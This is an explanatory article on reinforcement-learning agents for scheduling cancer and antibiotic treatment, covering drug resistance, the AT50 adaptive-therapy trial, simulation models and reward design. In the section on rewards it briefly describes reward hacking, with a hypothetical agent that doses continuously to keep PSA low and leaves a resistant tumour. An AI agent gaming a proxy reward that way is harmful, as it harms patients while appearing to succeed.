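# Reinforcement learning for treatment schedules: drug resistance, misspecified rewards and human-set constraints

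## Drug resistance and the treatment schedule as a control problem

Drug resistance is the ability of some cancer cells or microbes to survive a drug that kills or slows the others. It is a common reason why treatments stop working. *Mathematical Model-Driven Deep Learning Enables Personalized Adaptive Therapy* (Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues, 2024) attributes up to 90% of cancer deaths to resistance. Doctors can respond by choosing a different drug or by changing the schedule, meaning how much of a drug the patient takes and when doses pause and resume.

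Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers have begun to use it to search for treatment schedules that keep a drug working for longer. If the score covers only the next few months, the agent is not rewarded for sparing the drug and may exhaust its effectiveness.

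### How treatment selects for resistance

Some cells in a tumour may carry a mutation that protects them from a drug before the patient takes the first dose, and others become resistant during treatment. The drug kills sensitive cells while resistant ones go on dividing, so the resistant share of the tumour grows. Much the same happens in a bacterial infection, where an antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and the survivors pass their resistance to their descendants. Unlike in advanced cancer, a cure is a realistic goal when scheduling treatment for an infection, because the immune system can often clear the infection once it is weakened. The schedule also affects other people, because resistant bacteria can spread, and a schedule that suits one patient may leave the next with a drug that no longer works.

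Standard cancer treatment uses the maximum tolerated dose, which means giving as much drug, as often, as the patient can bear. The more cells the drug kills, the better the chance that none remain, which is a good reason for heavy dosing when a cure is possible. In many metastatic cancers (those that have spread from where they began), however, some resistant cells will survive any dose a patient could bear, and heavy dosing then has a drawback. Before treatment, the resistant cells had to compete for space and nutrients with a much larger population of sensitive ones. Once the drug has removed those competitors, the resistant cells grow faster, an effect biologists call competitive release. The tumour shrinks substantially for some months, then returns, made up mostly of cells the drug cannot kill, and possibly sooner than if some sensitive cells had stayed in place.

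Adaptive therapy tries to use that competition. Doctors treat until the tumour has shrunk by a set amount, pause while it still contains plenty of sensitive cells, and resume when it has grown back. During the pause the sensitive cells should outgrow the resistant ones, because resistance is usually a disadvantage when the drug is absent. For example, a cell that runs molecular pumps to expel a drug uses energy that its neighbours can use to divide. The regrown tumour should then respond to the same drug again.

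According to *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026), pausing treatment works only if resistant cells already exist, can survive the maximum tolerated dose, and compete with the sensitive cells. The drug must also not push sensitive cells into a tolerant state that outlasts the pause. The mathematician Robert Noble and his colleagues also start from evolutionary theory, but they argue for switching to a second drug while the tumour is still shrinking. Their proposal rests on mathematical models so far, according to NDTV's *Cancer Breakthrough*.

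### The AT50 trial

The main clinical evidence for adaptive therapy comes from a pilot trial at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, which enrolled men with metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer between June 2015 and January 2019. This cancer keeps growing even after treatment has cut testosterone to very low levels. All the men took abiraterone, which blocks an enzyme involved in making testosterone. Doctors monitored each man's cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein whose level roughly tracks the amount of tumour. Under the trial's rule, now called AT50, they stopped abiraterone once PSA had fallen to half its pretreatment level and restarted it once PSA had returned to its pretreatment level.

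Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, published early results from 11 men. The fuller report, by Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, covers 17. For comparison the team searched the hospital's charts and found 16 men who had met the entry requirements over the same period but had chosen standard continuous treatment. Median time to progression, judged on scans, was 33.5 months with AT50 and 14.3 months with continuous treatment, a gain of 19.2 months. Median overall survival was 58.5 months against 31.3. Four of the 17 men were still cycling on and off the drug without progression after 53 to 70 months, while all 16 men in the comparison group had progressed and died. On average the AT50 patients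 spent 46% of their time in the trial off abiraterone. (The paper's discussion section gives 54%, which is the share of time on the drug.)

These differences are large, but the men were not randomly assigned to a schedule. Men who agree to stop taking an effective cancer drug may well differ from those who prefer to continue, and in groups this small, a few unusually slow cancers on one side would shift the median substantially. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, raised a similar objection to the early report. The report gave no figures for three blood measurements that help predict how long a man will do well on abiraterone (lactate dehydrogenase, alkaline phosphatase and haemoglobin), so the groups could have had different prospects from the start. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous dosing until a well-run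 randomised trial shows otherwise.

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) published a *Response to Mistry*, and the 2022 report addresses part of the objection. Every man in its comparison group also had a PSA drop of more than half on abiraterone, and the two groups had similar pretreatment PSA levels and tumour grades. The report's table of patient characteristics still lacks the three blood measurements.

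The way the trial counted progression may also have favoured AT50. If a scan showed growth while a man was off abiraterone, he restarted the drug and stayed in the study. Men on continuous treatment were always on the drug, so any growth on their scans counted as progression. This is a reasonable way to judge when abiraterone has stopped working, but the two median times to progression may not measure quite the same thing. The survival figures are not affected by this difference.

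Earlier trials of intermittent therapy, which also pauses hormone treatment, give another reason for caution. When researchers randomised men with metastatic, castration-sensitive prostate cancer to intermittent or continuous treatment, neither proved superior. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the men first had eight months of continuous treatment and could pause only if their PSA fell below 4 ng/ml, by which point, in computer simulations, hardly any sensitive cells remained to compete with resistant ones. This is plausible, though the explanation came after the results and from the same kind of model that motivated AT50. The team applies the same reasoning to its own trial. Some men stayed on abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had halved because the protocol required a scan to confirm the response, and simulations suggest that this delay shortened the time before their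 cancer progressed.

The benefit of pausing treatment depends heavily on how strongly the cells compete. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to the men's PSA records, they estimated that a sensitive cell holds back the growth of resistant cells about six times as strongly as another resistant cell does. At that ratio, the resistant population shrinks during each pause, and in the simulation cycling can continue indefinitely. At the ratio of two they had assumed before the trial, pauses only delay failure, and at 0.8 adaptive therapy does not work at all.

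No randomised trial has yet settled the question. In *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, Browning, Crossley and colleagues (2026) expected the first fully randomised results in 2027. These could come from ANZadapt, which compares adaptive with continuous abiraterone or enzalutamide in the same kind of prostate cancer. The *ANZadapt* entry in the US trial registry lists a planned enrolment of 168, and the *ANZadapt* page of the trial's sponsor, ANZUP, lists it as in follow-up and gives no results. In ovarian cancer, the ACTOv trial will randomise 80 women at nine UK hospitals, according to the Anticancer Fund's *First patients for trial that investigates adaptive treatment for ovarian cancer*. Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy* gives 30 November 2026 as the end of recruitment, so results are probably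 not due soon.

### A monthly choice between treating and pausing

AT50 applies the same two thresholds to every man, but Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer* that patients' responses to adaptive therapy vary widely. In *Learning to Adapt*, Gallagher (2024) asks whether 50% is the best threshold for anyone, and whether a single threshold could suit everyone. Reinforcement learning is one way to look for answers.

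A doctor sees a man with prostate cancer once a month and must decide whether the patient takes abiraterone or pauses it until the next visit. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem this way. The table gives the standard vocabulary and adds a simple reward and a discount factor to complete the example.

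| Term | Meaning | In the monthly choice |
|---|---|---|
| State | The true condition of the patient at a given moment | The numbers of sensitive and resistant cells |
| Observation | What the agent can see of the state | This month's PSA reading |
| Action | What the agent can do | Treat until the next visit, or pause |
| Policy | The rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed | AT50, or a rule that the agent learns |
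| Reward | The number the agent receives at each step and learns to accumulate | 1 for each month without progression |
| Horizon | The stretch of time over which rewards count | 65 months of 28 days, about five years |
| Discount factor | A number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future | 0.999 |

The problem is hard because the agent sees only noisy, late or incomplete signs of the tumour's true state, a condition called partial observability. Two men can have the same PSA this month while one tumour is almost entirely sensitive and the other is half resistant, and the right action for each may differ. PSA is also a noisy measure of tumour size. In one simulation by Browning and colleagues, it ran about 20% low for several months while the tumour did not change.

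AT50 is a policy, though nobody trained it. Suppose a man starts with a PSA of 40. He takes abiraterone until a reading is 20 or below, then stays off it through readings of 25 and 33 until one reaches 40. At a reading of 30, the rule has him continue whatever he is already doing, whether that is taking the drug or pausing it. A learned policy can use more of his history, such as how fast PSA fell in the first cycle or whether each rebound comes sooner than the last.

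The agent's score is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … up to the horizon, where r₀ is this month's reward, r₁ is next month's, and γ is the discount factor. Small changes in γ have a large effect over five years. A progression-free month 60 months from now counts for 94% as much as one now if γ is 0.999, but only 0.2% as much if γ is 0.9. At 0.9, the fifth year therefore has almost no influence on what the agent learns, even though resistance causes treatment to fail late. Gallagher and colleagues chose 0.999 to put overall outcomes ahead of short-term ones.

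Training consists of trying actions, adding up the rewards, and adjusting the policy so that actions with higher total rewards become more likely. Gallagher and colleagues ran 2,600 rounds of training in their first test. That would be impossible with a real patient, who goes through treatment only once, so researchers train on virtual patients, which are sets of equations that predict how a tumour will respond to each dose.

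Patients have received adaptive therapy with fixed rules in the AT50 trial and in ongoing randomised trials, but none have been treated with the learned policies of Gallagher and colleagues or Xie and colleagues. Both teams used real patients' PSA records to set their simulations' parameters, but they trained and scored their agents entirely in simulation, so the longer times to progression they report are for simulated patients. The antibiotic-scheduling agents that Gallagher and colleagues cite as precedents also learned on simulated bacteria.

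### True objective, reward and limits

The true objective is what the people responsible want the treatment to achieve, whether or not the reward expresses it. For a man with incurable prostate cancer, it might be a longer life with little pain and tolerable side effects, though he and his doctor might weigh these differently. No monthly blood test measures that. A reward has to be a number that a computer can calculate at every step, so designers use a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for the true objective. Time without progression is an obvious candidate, but designers still have to decide what counts as progression and whether to reward anything else. Gallagher and colleagues define progression as growth to 20% above the tumour's starting size, and they add a bonus for time off the drug, which amounts to a judgement about what that time is worth.

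Time to progression also omits the risk of metastasis. Adaptive therapy keeps the tumour fairly large, and a large tumour has more cells at its surface from which the cancer can spread. Browning and colleagues assume that the rate of spread is proportional to surface area, which grows as volume to the power 2/3. Under that assumption, a tumour that cycles between half and all of its starting volume spreads at 63% to 100% of the starting rate, while one that continuous treatment has shrunk to a tenth spreads at about 22%. In their simulations, adaptive therapy delayed progression in patients whose cancer would eventually relapse, but it could be worse than continuous treatment once the risk of metastasis was included. Their model also put the probability of relapse at only about 43%, so most of the simulated patients would have done better on continuous treatment. These results depend on the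 model's assumptions, but a reward of one point for each progression-free month would omit the risk of metastasis even if those assumptions were correct.

People can also set limits on an agent that apply whatever the reward. In the AT50 protocol, for example, a man whose scan showed growth during a pause had to restart abiraterone regardless of his PSA, and the background treatment that kept testosterone low continued throughout. A penalty inside the reward, by contrast, can be outweighed by other gains. Suppose a month of severe side effects subtracts half a point from the agent's reward, and the dose that causes them adds two progression-free months. The agent scores higher by giving the dose. A rule that forbids the dose removes that option, but somebody has to decide beforehand which doses to forbid, and can get that wrong too.

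Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward and the true objective. A reward that counts progression-free months but leaves out metastasis is misspecified even before an agent trains on it. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective. An agent rewarded for low PSA readings would be reward hacking if it dosed continuously, scored well for a year, and left the patient with a resistant tumour that a lighter schedule would have held back. Neither term implies intent. The agent only adjusts its actions to raise a number, and the people who wrote the reward may have had the patient's interests in mind.

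## Choosing the disease model, the measurements and the permitted actions

An agent that learns by trial and error needs many trials. Engelhardt (2019), in *Dynamic Control of Stochastic Evolution*, trained an antibiotic-dosing agent called CelluDose on about 50,000 complete courses of treatment with one drug, and on about 130,000 when it had two drugs to choose from. Because the infections were simulated, this took about ten hours for one drug and a little over a day for two on a desktop processor. An agent could instead be trained on hospital records, but these contain only schedules that doctors have already tried, so it could not learn from them what an untried schedule would have done.

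The drawback is that the agent learns to treat only the disease its simulator models. If every cell in a simulated tumour responds to the drug, no schedule can breed resistance, and nothing in training would teach the agent to spare the drug. Engelhardt notes that two earlier reinforcement learning agents for chemotherapy were trained on uniform tumours of this kind. A model that does include resistance assumes a particular form of it, and the best response depends on why the drug is failing. It may be to pause treatment, raise the dose or change drugs. The agents' results all come from simulation, although some of the simulators are based on laboratory measurements or patients' records.

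### A tumour of sensitive and resistant cells

Gallagher and colleagues trained their adaptive-therapy agents on a two-population Lotka–Volterra model, a type of model that ecologists use for species competing for the same resources. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment*, used the same model for theirs. With S for the number of sensitive cells and R for the number of resistant ones, it reads:

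dS/dt = rₛS × (1 − (S + R)/K) × (1 − kD) − mₛS

dR/dt = rᵣR × (1 − (S + R)/K) − mᵣR

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. On the right, rₛS and rᵣR are the rates at which they would grow with unlimited room. Gallagher and colleagues set rₛ to 0.027 per day, at which the population would double about every 26 days. They let rᵣ range from half of rₛ up to the same value, since resistance may slow a cell's division. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that space and nutrients can support, so 1 − (S + R)/K is the share of it still free. The two kinds of cell compete through this factor, because each additional cell of either kind leaves less room for both.

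The factor 1 − kD represents the drug, where D is 1 during treatment and 0 during a pause. Gallagher and colleagues set k to 1.5, so treatment multiplies the growth of the sensitive cells by −0.5, and they decline half as fast as they would otherwise have grown. The equation for resistant cells has no such factor, so the drug does not affect them. The last terms, mₛS and mᵣR, are natural deaths, which happen with or without treatment.

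In Gallagher and colleagues' first virtual patient, the total burden is 0.75 and the resistant burden is 0.01, on a scale where capacity is 1. His natural cell death rate is set to zero. A quarter of the capacity is free, so the resistant cells grow at 0.25 of their maximum rate. Removing the sensitive cells would leave 0.99 of the capacity free, and the resistant cells would then grow at 0.99 of their maximum rate, about four times as fast. Resistance carries no growth penalty in this patient, so their doubling time would fall from about 103 days to about 26. This effect is called competitive release, and in this model it comes entirely from the free-capacity factor that both cell types share.

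AT50 would keep this patient's burden between about 0.375 and 0.75, so his resistant cells would grow at between 0.25 and 0.625 of their maximum rate. That is slower than under continuous treatment, but the resistant population never shrinks. Pausing treatment helps more in the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the AT50 trial, because sensitive cells compete much more strongly than resistant cells in that model, whereas Ma and colleagues count the two types equally.

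Resistant cells are present in this model from the start, and cells never switch between sensitive and resistant. Ma and colleagues justify leaving out new mutations by citing earlier work in which mutations during treatment did not substantially change the main results. They also simplify by assuming that the drug has no effect on resistant cells, so the agent can only delay progression, not cure the disease.

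A simulated patient can also remain progression-free forever with a tumour that no longer responds to treatment, because the model limits how large the tumour can grow. Once only resistant cells remain, they multiply until division balances natural death, at a burden of K(1 − mᵣ/rᵣ). If cells die at half the rate at which they can divide, that burden is half of capacity. A tumour that began at 0.42 of capacity would have to grow by 20%, to 0.504, to count as progressing, but it stops growing at 0.5.

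Gallagher and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted the model to 12 men whose cancer had progressed in an earlier trial of intermittent hormone therapy. Only seven of the 12 progressed in simulation within 5,000 days, which the team attributes partly to the trial's different definition of progression and partly to the spurious plateau. The team trained the agent on those seven. This was reasonable because the other five gave no usable benchmark, but it means the agent trained only on men whose progression the model could reproduce.

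A close fit to patient data would not settle which model is right either. *Adaptive Therapy for Metastatic Melanoma* (2021) fitted a Lotka–Volterra model and a second model to the same blood readings from eight patients. Both fitted well, with an R² of 0.84 and 0.81 respectively (1 would be a perfect fit). Within each model, many sets of parameters fitted a given patient about equally well, so the study kept the best 50 for each patient. Chemotherapy models have a similar problem. According to *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy* (2021), the rates in its tumour model are "incredibly difficult to measure in practice", and the available values are averages from mice.

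### Resistance in simulated bacteria

*Darwinian Approaches for Cancer Treatment* (2021) classes Lotka–Volterra models as deterministic, so the same schedule always produces the same outcome. The bacterial simulators include chance because the course of an infection can depend heavily on which mutation appears first.

One way to do this is with a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness, often the growth rate, to every genotype (here, every combination of the mutations under study). In *Rational Design of Antibiotic Treatment Plans*, Mira, Crona and colleagues (2015) studied four mutations in TEM β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down β-lactam antibiotics such as amoxicillin. Each mutation is present or absent, giving 2⁴ = 16 genotypes. The team measured in the laboratory how fast bacteria with each genotype grew under each of 15 β-lactam drugs, producing one landscape per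 drug.

Weaver, King and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning informs optimal treatment strategies to limit antibiotic resistance*, trained agents to treat simulated *E. coli* on these landscapes, building on a preprint of the same title by Weaver, Maltas and Scott (2023). In the preprint's main set-up, an agent picks one of the 15 drugs each simulated day for 20 days and earns more reward the slower the bacteria grow. All the bacteria share one genotype at a time. The population can move only to a genotype that differs by a single mutation and grows faster under the current drug. If several genotypes meet these conditions, chance determines which one comes next. *Steering Evolution with Sequential Therapy to Prevent the Emergence of Bacterial Antibiotic Resistance* (Nichol, Jeavons and colleagues, 2015) had already described evolution as this kind of biased random walk and shown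 mathematically that the order of the drugs matters.

Switching drugs is useful here because of collateral sensitivity, in which cells that become resistant to one drug become more susceptible to another. On the landscapes, this means a genotype grows well under the first drug and badly under the second. An agent can use the first drug to drive the bacteria towards that genotype and then give the second. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, warn that these relationships can vary. Two populations may become resistant to the same drug through different mutations, and perhaps only one will then be vulnerable to the next drug. A simulator that draws the mutations at random includes this risk, which a simple list of good drug pairs would leave out.

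One decision in the preprint shows why the agent has to look ahead. When the bacteria carry a particular single mutation, amoxicillin gives the lowest growth that day. But it also pushes them back to the original genotype, from which most of the drugs lead to the same single mutant, the worst position on the landscape for treatment. An agent that minimized only the current day's growth would repeat this cycle indefinitely. The trained agents mostly gave cefotaxime instead, which allowed somewhat faster growth for one step but moved the population to a double mutant that the other drugs could control better.

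Weaver and colleagues' landscapes cover four positions in a genome of about five million base pairs. The 2024 paper also uses artificial landscapes of up to 1,024 genotypes (the equivalent of ten mutations), and Weaver and colleagues report that drug cycling still kept fitness low in these larger landscapes. The assumption of one genotype at a time is harder to defend for cancer because, as Parks and colleagues point out, tumours often contain several competing lineages evolving at once.

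CelluDose allows for several lineages. Each simulated infection starts with one to ten million susceptible bacteria per millilitre. Every cell division has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one of three more resistant types, and random deaths can wipe out a new strain before it establishes itself. As in the tumour model, the strains compete for limited resources. The one-drug agent learned to give a low dose by default, raise it when a resistant strain appeared, and lower it again once the strain was gone. With two drugs, the agent switched to the second when it detected strains that the first could not control. Engelhardt reports that in 1,000 test infections with each version, the agent eliminated the bacteria within the allowed seven days every time.

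Much of the perfect score is due to the simulator. Early in its training, the one-drug agent gave such high doses that no treatment failed, so a steady heavy dose would also have cured every infection. The agent then learned to get the same result with less drug, which is useful because lower doses are less toxic. But no simulated strain could withstand every dose of every drug, so the test provides little evidence about infections with strains that can.

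*Reinforcement learning for adaptive control of phenotypically heterogeneous bacterial populations* (Kratz, Wen and colleagues, 2025) models resistance that needs no mutation. When the antibiotic damages a simulated cell, the cell makes more stress proteins, which repair the damage, so a cell that survives is harder to kill with the next dose. If the drug stops, the protein level falls and the cell becomes susceptible again. The agents could only give or withhold the drug, and all of them learned to pause it, which let the bacteria grow for a while but made the next dose more effective. In every nutrient environment, the agents did at least as well as the best fixed schedule of doses and pauses that the researchers tried.

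The same team then added mutations that changed how much stress protein a cell could make. The agents' advantage shrank as mutations became more frequent, and once the chance of a mutation passed 0.4 per division, they did no better than constant treatment. At realistic mutation rates, which are far lower, the agents stayed well ahead over the three simulated days. Training on mutating bacteria did not help. Kratz and colleagues think this is because the learning method assumes fixed rules for how the population responds, while accumulating mutations keep changing those rules, so the same growth rate comes to mean something different. They expect the agents to perform worse as mutations build up, so a three-day simulation is limited evidence about a long illness.

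These agents have learned nearly opposite policies, each suited to its own simulator. When bacteria survive a dose, CelluDose tends to give more of the drug or switch to another, while Kratz and colleagues' agents tend to pause treatment. A doctor who sees only that the bacteria are still growing would not know which simulator was more accurate.

CelluDose and the landscape preprint helped to establish this way of working, and both proposed experiments on real bacteria as a next step. Much of the later work has enlarged the simulations. Kratz and colleagues added the inner workings of individual cells, and newer landscape models, known as fitness seascapes, let fitness depend on the drug concentration. Medical Economics (2025) reports on one such model from the group behind the landscape agents, in which missed or late doses at the start of treatment contributed more to resistance than researchers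 had believed. The original landscapes could not have shown this because their drug concentration never changes. In cancer, *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* (2026) describes a move from agents that adjusted chemotherapy to the state of the tumour towards agents that exploit competition between its cells. In September 2026, Parks and colleagues still described many demonstrations of evolutionary control as theoretical, computational or microbial, with few in cancer.

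### What the agent observes

A simulator stores everything about its patient, so the designer has to decide how much of this the agent observes. An agent that observes everything will usually score better, but its policy cannot be used in a clinic that cannot make the same measurements. The table compares the main choices.

| Agent | What it observes | What it may do | What this hides or rules out |
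|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour agents on the Lotka–Volterra model | Total tumour burden | Treat or pause; in some versions, choose the number of treatment days | Hides the resistant share; rules out reduced doses and a second drug |
| Landscape agent, genotype version | The exact genotype | Choose one of 15 drugs | Hides nothing in the simulator, but needs a genetic test at every step; rules out pauses and dose changes |
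| Landscape agent, fitness version | Current fitness and the previous drug | Choose one of 15 drugs | Hides which mutations the bacteria carry; rules out pauses and dose changes |
| CelluDose | The concentration of each cell type | Set any dose of one or two drugs | Hides differences within a type; needs very sensitive tests |
| Stress-response agent | Growth rate, with 30 steps of history | Give or withhold the drug; in some versions, also control nutrients | Hides stress-protein levels and differences between cells; rules out a second drug |

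In a preprint, Weaver and colleagues tested how much worse an agent performs when it observes less. They trained 100 agents that received the genotype and 100 that received only the population's current fitness and the last drug given. They compared these with random drug choice, every two-drug cycle, and the best possible policy, calculated from complete knowledge of the landscapes. All 100 genotype agents beat both random choice and the two-drug cycles, and some came close to the best possible policy. Of the fitness agents, 98 beat random choice, and the group on average beat every two-drug cycle. Fitness is a poorer guide because two genotypes can grow equally fast under the current drug but respond quite differently to the next one.

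The team then added random error to the fitness readings. At one high setting, the error had a standard deviation of about 1.4, roughly as large as the fitness values. The agents still held average fitness to 1.41, compared with 1.88 for random drug choice. They may not have needed the readings to do this, because each agent also received the name of the last drug it gave. It could have used that to follow a decent fixed rotation, which would probably beat random choice too. Comparing the agents with the best fixed rotation at the same noise level would show how much the measurements helped.

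In their 2024 paper, Weaver and colleagues add delayed measurements and conclude that agents can learn effective policies despite them. Such delays are realistic because a laboratory may need a day or more to grow and test a sample. In a simulation where the population can change genotype every day, the agent may be choosing a drug for bacteria whose genotype has since changed.

CelluDose needs far more information. Every four hours it receives the concentration of each cell type, including resistant strains that have only just appeared. Engelhardt cites a laboratory method that detected resistant bacteria making up as little as a millionth of a population, but acknowledges that such techniques need to become more automated and efficient before clinics could use them routinely. CelluDose also receives a growth rate calculated from the simulator's equations, and Engelhardt found this rate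 instrumental in getting the agent to learn a good policy. For a real infection, the accuracy of the rate would depend on the accuracy of those equations.

An agent without better measurements can partly compensate by using past ones. For example, a burden that has barely moved after a month on the drug suggests that many of the cells are resistant. The tumour agents of Gallagher and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier readings. Kratz and colleagues instead gave their agents the last 30 growth rates and actions along with the current reading. After training, the agents gave the antibiotic mostly when stress-protein levels were low and withheld it when they were high, although they never received those levels. This still worked when the researchers made the nutrient supply fluctuate and hid that from the agents too. IAIFI,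 a US research institute for AI and physics, describes a related project in which Kratz and Adamczyk also give the agent past observations, for cells whose response depends on earlier treatment. They plan to add randomness and the spread and decay of drugs in the body, and eventually to use experimental data.

History cannot replace every test, and the more informative tests have drawbacks. A biopsy, for example, can show which kinds of cell a tumour contains, but it is too invasive to repeat every week. In *Information and Optimization in Markov Decision Process Models of Drug Protocols* (2026), Pachter treats how often to measure as part of the problem, and calculates how much treatment could improve with more information. The result could help doctors decide how often to take biopsies. Partial observability therefore depends on the designer's choices as well as on the disease.

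### What the agent may do

The list of permitted actions limits what an agent can discover. Weaver and colleagues' agents must choose one of 15 drugs every day, so they could never learn whether a day without drugs would help. The tumour agents can pause treatment but have no second drug, so they cannot exploit collateral sensitivity. CelluDose can vary the dose continuously and combine two drugs, which suits an automated drip in intensive care better than tablets taken at home.

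Ma and colleagues show how much a small change to the permitted actions can matter. They assumed a clinic visit every 30 days, at which the doctor either starts treatment or leaves the patient off it until the next visit. For one virtual patient, the best rule that treated for the full 30 days delayed progression for 2,565 days. When they allowed treatment for only part of the interval, the best rule gave the drug for 19 days out of 30 and delayed progression for 402 days longer. The shorter course left more of the drug-sensitive cells alive to compete with the resistant ones. Of the other six patients, one gained nothing and the rest gained between 16 and 90 days.

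Those figures come from fixed rules, which the team optimised separately for each patient. The team also trained agents with four sets of permitted treatment lengths: 0 or 30 days, 0 or 15, 0 or 19, and any whole number from 0 to 30. Agents limited to the same fixed number of days as the rules performed about as well as the rules, while agents that could choose any length could delay progression further. For this tumour model, the permitted treatment lengths may matter more than whether treatment is decided by a trained agent or a simple threshold.

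Less frequent treatment decisions can work better. Gallagher and colleagues' agent learns a probability of treating and draws each decision at random, so the same virtual patient can receive many different schedules. Over 100 runs on one patient, the shortest time to progression was almost a third of the longest. The agent beat AT50 on average, but a patient would have had a significant chance of doing worse with it than with AT50. When the researchers had the agent decide less often, outcomes varied less and it beat AT50 consistently.

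A choice between full dose and none also rules out intermediate doses. In *Deep learning for adaptive chemotherapy*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let their agent set any dose within a continuous range, using a model of tumour, normal and immune cells. Including normal cells lets the agent balance damage to the tumour against damage to healthy tissue. The Lotka–Volterra tumour model has no healthy tissue, so side effects can influence an agent trained on it only if the designer adds them to the reward.

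Of the new actions in these studies, controlling nutrients has the largest effect. Kratz and colleagues first tested two fixed plans. Giving the antibiotic with extra nutrients never eliminated the bacteria, and giving it while cutting nutrients worked only some of the time. They then let the agent control both the antibiotic and the nutrients, and it eliminated the population in every trial. When the bacteria started out short of food, the agent first fed them without the drug, which made them grow and become more susceptible. It then cut the food and gave the antibiotic at the same time, repeating the sequence if some bacteria survived. An experimenter could do this in a laboratory culture, but Kratz and colleagues acknowledge that nutrient levels in a patient are often beyond direct control. Where they are, clinicians could not carry out the nutrient changes the policy requires.

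## Writing a reward for one patient: adaptive cancer therapy

After choosing the disease model, the measurements and the permitted actions, the designer must write a reward. In adaptive therapy, the reward has to favour accepting a larger tumour now so that the drug still works later. The three main ways to do this are to reward each step before progression, to penalise the agent at each step for the resistant cells present, and to add a terminal penalty for whatever tumour remains when the simulation ends. All the results below come from simulated tumours, some of them fitted to patients' records.

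Rewarding time before progression requires the least information. The designer only needs the tumour's size relative to its starting size, which PSA roughly tracks in prostate cancer. The reward penalises resistance indirectly, because if the agent's doses favour resistant cells, the tumour progresses sooner and the reward stops. But the agent has to connect a dose in the second month with a loss that may come more than a year later. The agent also receives the same reward for any size below the progression limit, whether the tumour is at 50% or 119% of its starting size.

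A penalty for resistant cells gives the agent feedback much earlier, but it requires knowing how many there are. Gallagher and colleagues point out that there is no direct way to count them in a real patient. A simulator tracks the number, so a designer could use it in the reward during training and still give the finished policy only PSA readings.

The designer would also have to penalise sensitive cells. In Gallagher and colleagues' first virtual patient, both cell types grow at the same rate without the drug. If he is never treated, his tumour grows to capacity, but the resistant burden rises only from 0.01 to about 0.013 because sensitive cells take up the space. An agent penalised only for resistant cells would therefore learn to withhold the drug.

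A terminal cost requires measuring the final tumour, and preferably its composition, since a small resistant tumour is worse for the patient than a small sensitive one. The designer also has to decide how large to make the cost, which stands in for everything that happens to the patient after the simulation stops.

Alizade and Hajipour (2026), in *Double Q‐Learning for Intelligent Multi‐Drug Scheduling in Cancer Chemotherapy Optimisation*, used none of these methods. Their agent treats a simulated lung cancer with three drugs. Each day it earns 50 times the fraction by which the tumour shrank, minus half a point for every unit of total toxicity above a limit. It reduced about 460 billion cells to 80, all resistant to all three drugs. At the model's growth rate, those 80 cells would take about six years to regrow to the original number, so this is not obviously a bad schedule. But the agent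 had no incentive to keep a drug effective against the regrown tumour, because it would have earned the same reward if the 80 remaining cells had been sensitive, given the same tumour sizes and toxicity along the way.

### A reward for time and for breaks

Gallagher and colleagues give their agent a reward of 0.1 for each step the patient survives without progression, and another 0.05 if the step is untreated. The agent receives −0.1 when the tumour passes 120% of its starting size, and 5 if the patient reaches 30 years. The team chose patients who progress well before 30 years, so the 30-year reward should rarely matter.

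According to the team's supplement, the −0.1 replaces the usual 0.1 for that step, so progression directly reduces the reward by only 0.2, as much as two treated steps do. The main loss is the reward the agent would have earned had the patient stayed progression-free.

The network takes only the tumour's size as input and outputs a probability of treating and an estimate of the total future reward. The training algorithm scores each decision by whether it led to more or less reward than estimated. Several copies of the network train in parallel on virtual patients and send their adjustments to a shared network.

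In the first test, the team trained and tested the agent on the same virtual patient and let it make a treatment decision every day. Over 100 runs, average time to progression was 745 days (95% confidence interval 688 to 802), compared with 662 under AT50 and 450 under continuous treatment. Other parts of the paper give different numbers. A figure caption gives 672 days for AT50 and 451 for continuous treatment, and the supplement puts the agent's average lead over AT50 at more than 200 days, whereas the main text implies 83. On the main text's figures, AT50 gains 212 days over continuous treatment, and the agent's further gain over AT50 is much smaller, even though the agent had trained on this exact patient.

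### What a day off the drug is worth

The reward contains an exchange rate between time and treatment. Ignoring discounting and the special payments at the end, a schedule scores

0.1 × T + 0.05 × H

where T is the number of steps before progression and H is the number of those steps without treatment. Losing one treated step costs 0.1, and each added holiday step brings in 0.05, so two added holiday steps repay one lost treated step.

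A schedule with a shorter time to progression can therefore score higher. Suppose one schedule delays progression for 1,000 days, 300 of them untreated, and another delays it for 900 days, 600 of them untreated. The first scores 100 + 15 = 115 and the second scores 90 + 30 = 120, so an agent would give up 100 progression-free days for 300 more days off the drug. Because an untreated day earns 0.15 and a treated day earns 0.1, the agent would never give up more than a third of the time to progression in exchange for untreated days.

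Some patients might accept that trade. A man with severe side effects may well prefer 900 days with long breaks from the drug, and Gallagher and colleagues suggest changing the weight on drug use for patients who struggle to complete treatment. But the terms of that trade should then come from the patient, and here they do not. Ma and colleagues, who reused the three values but dropped the 30-year reward, say they chose the weights heuristically rather than fitting them to data.

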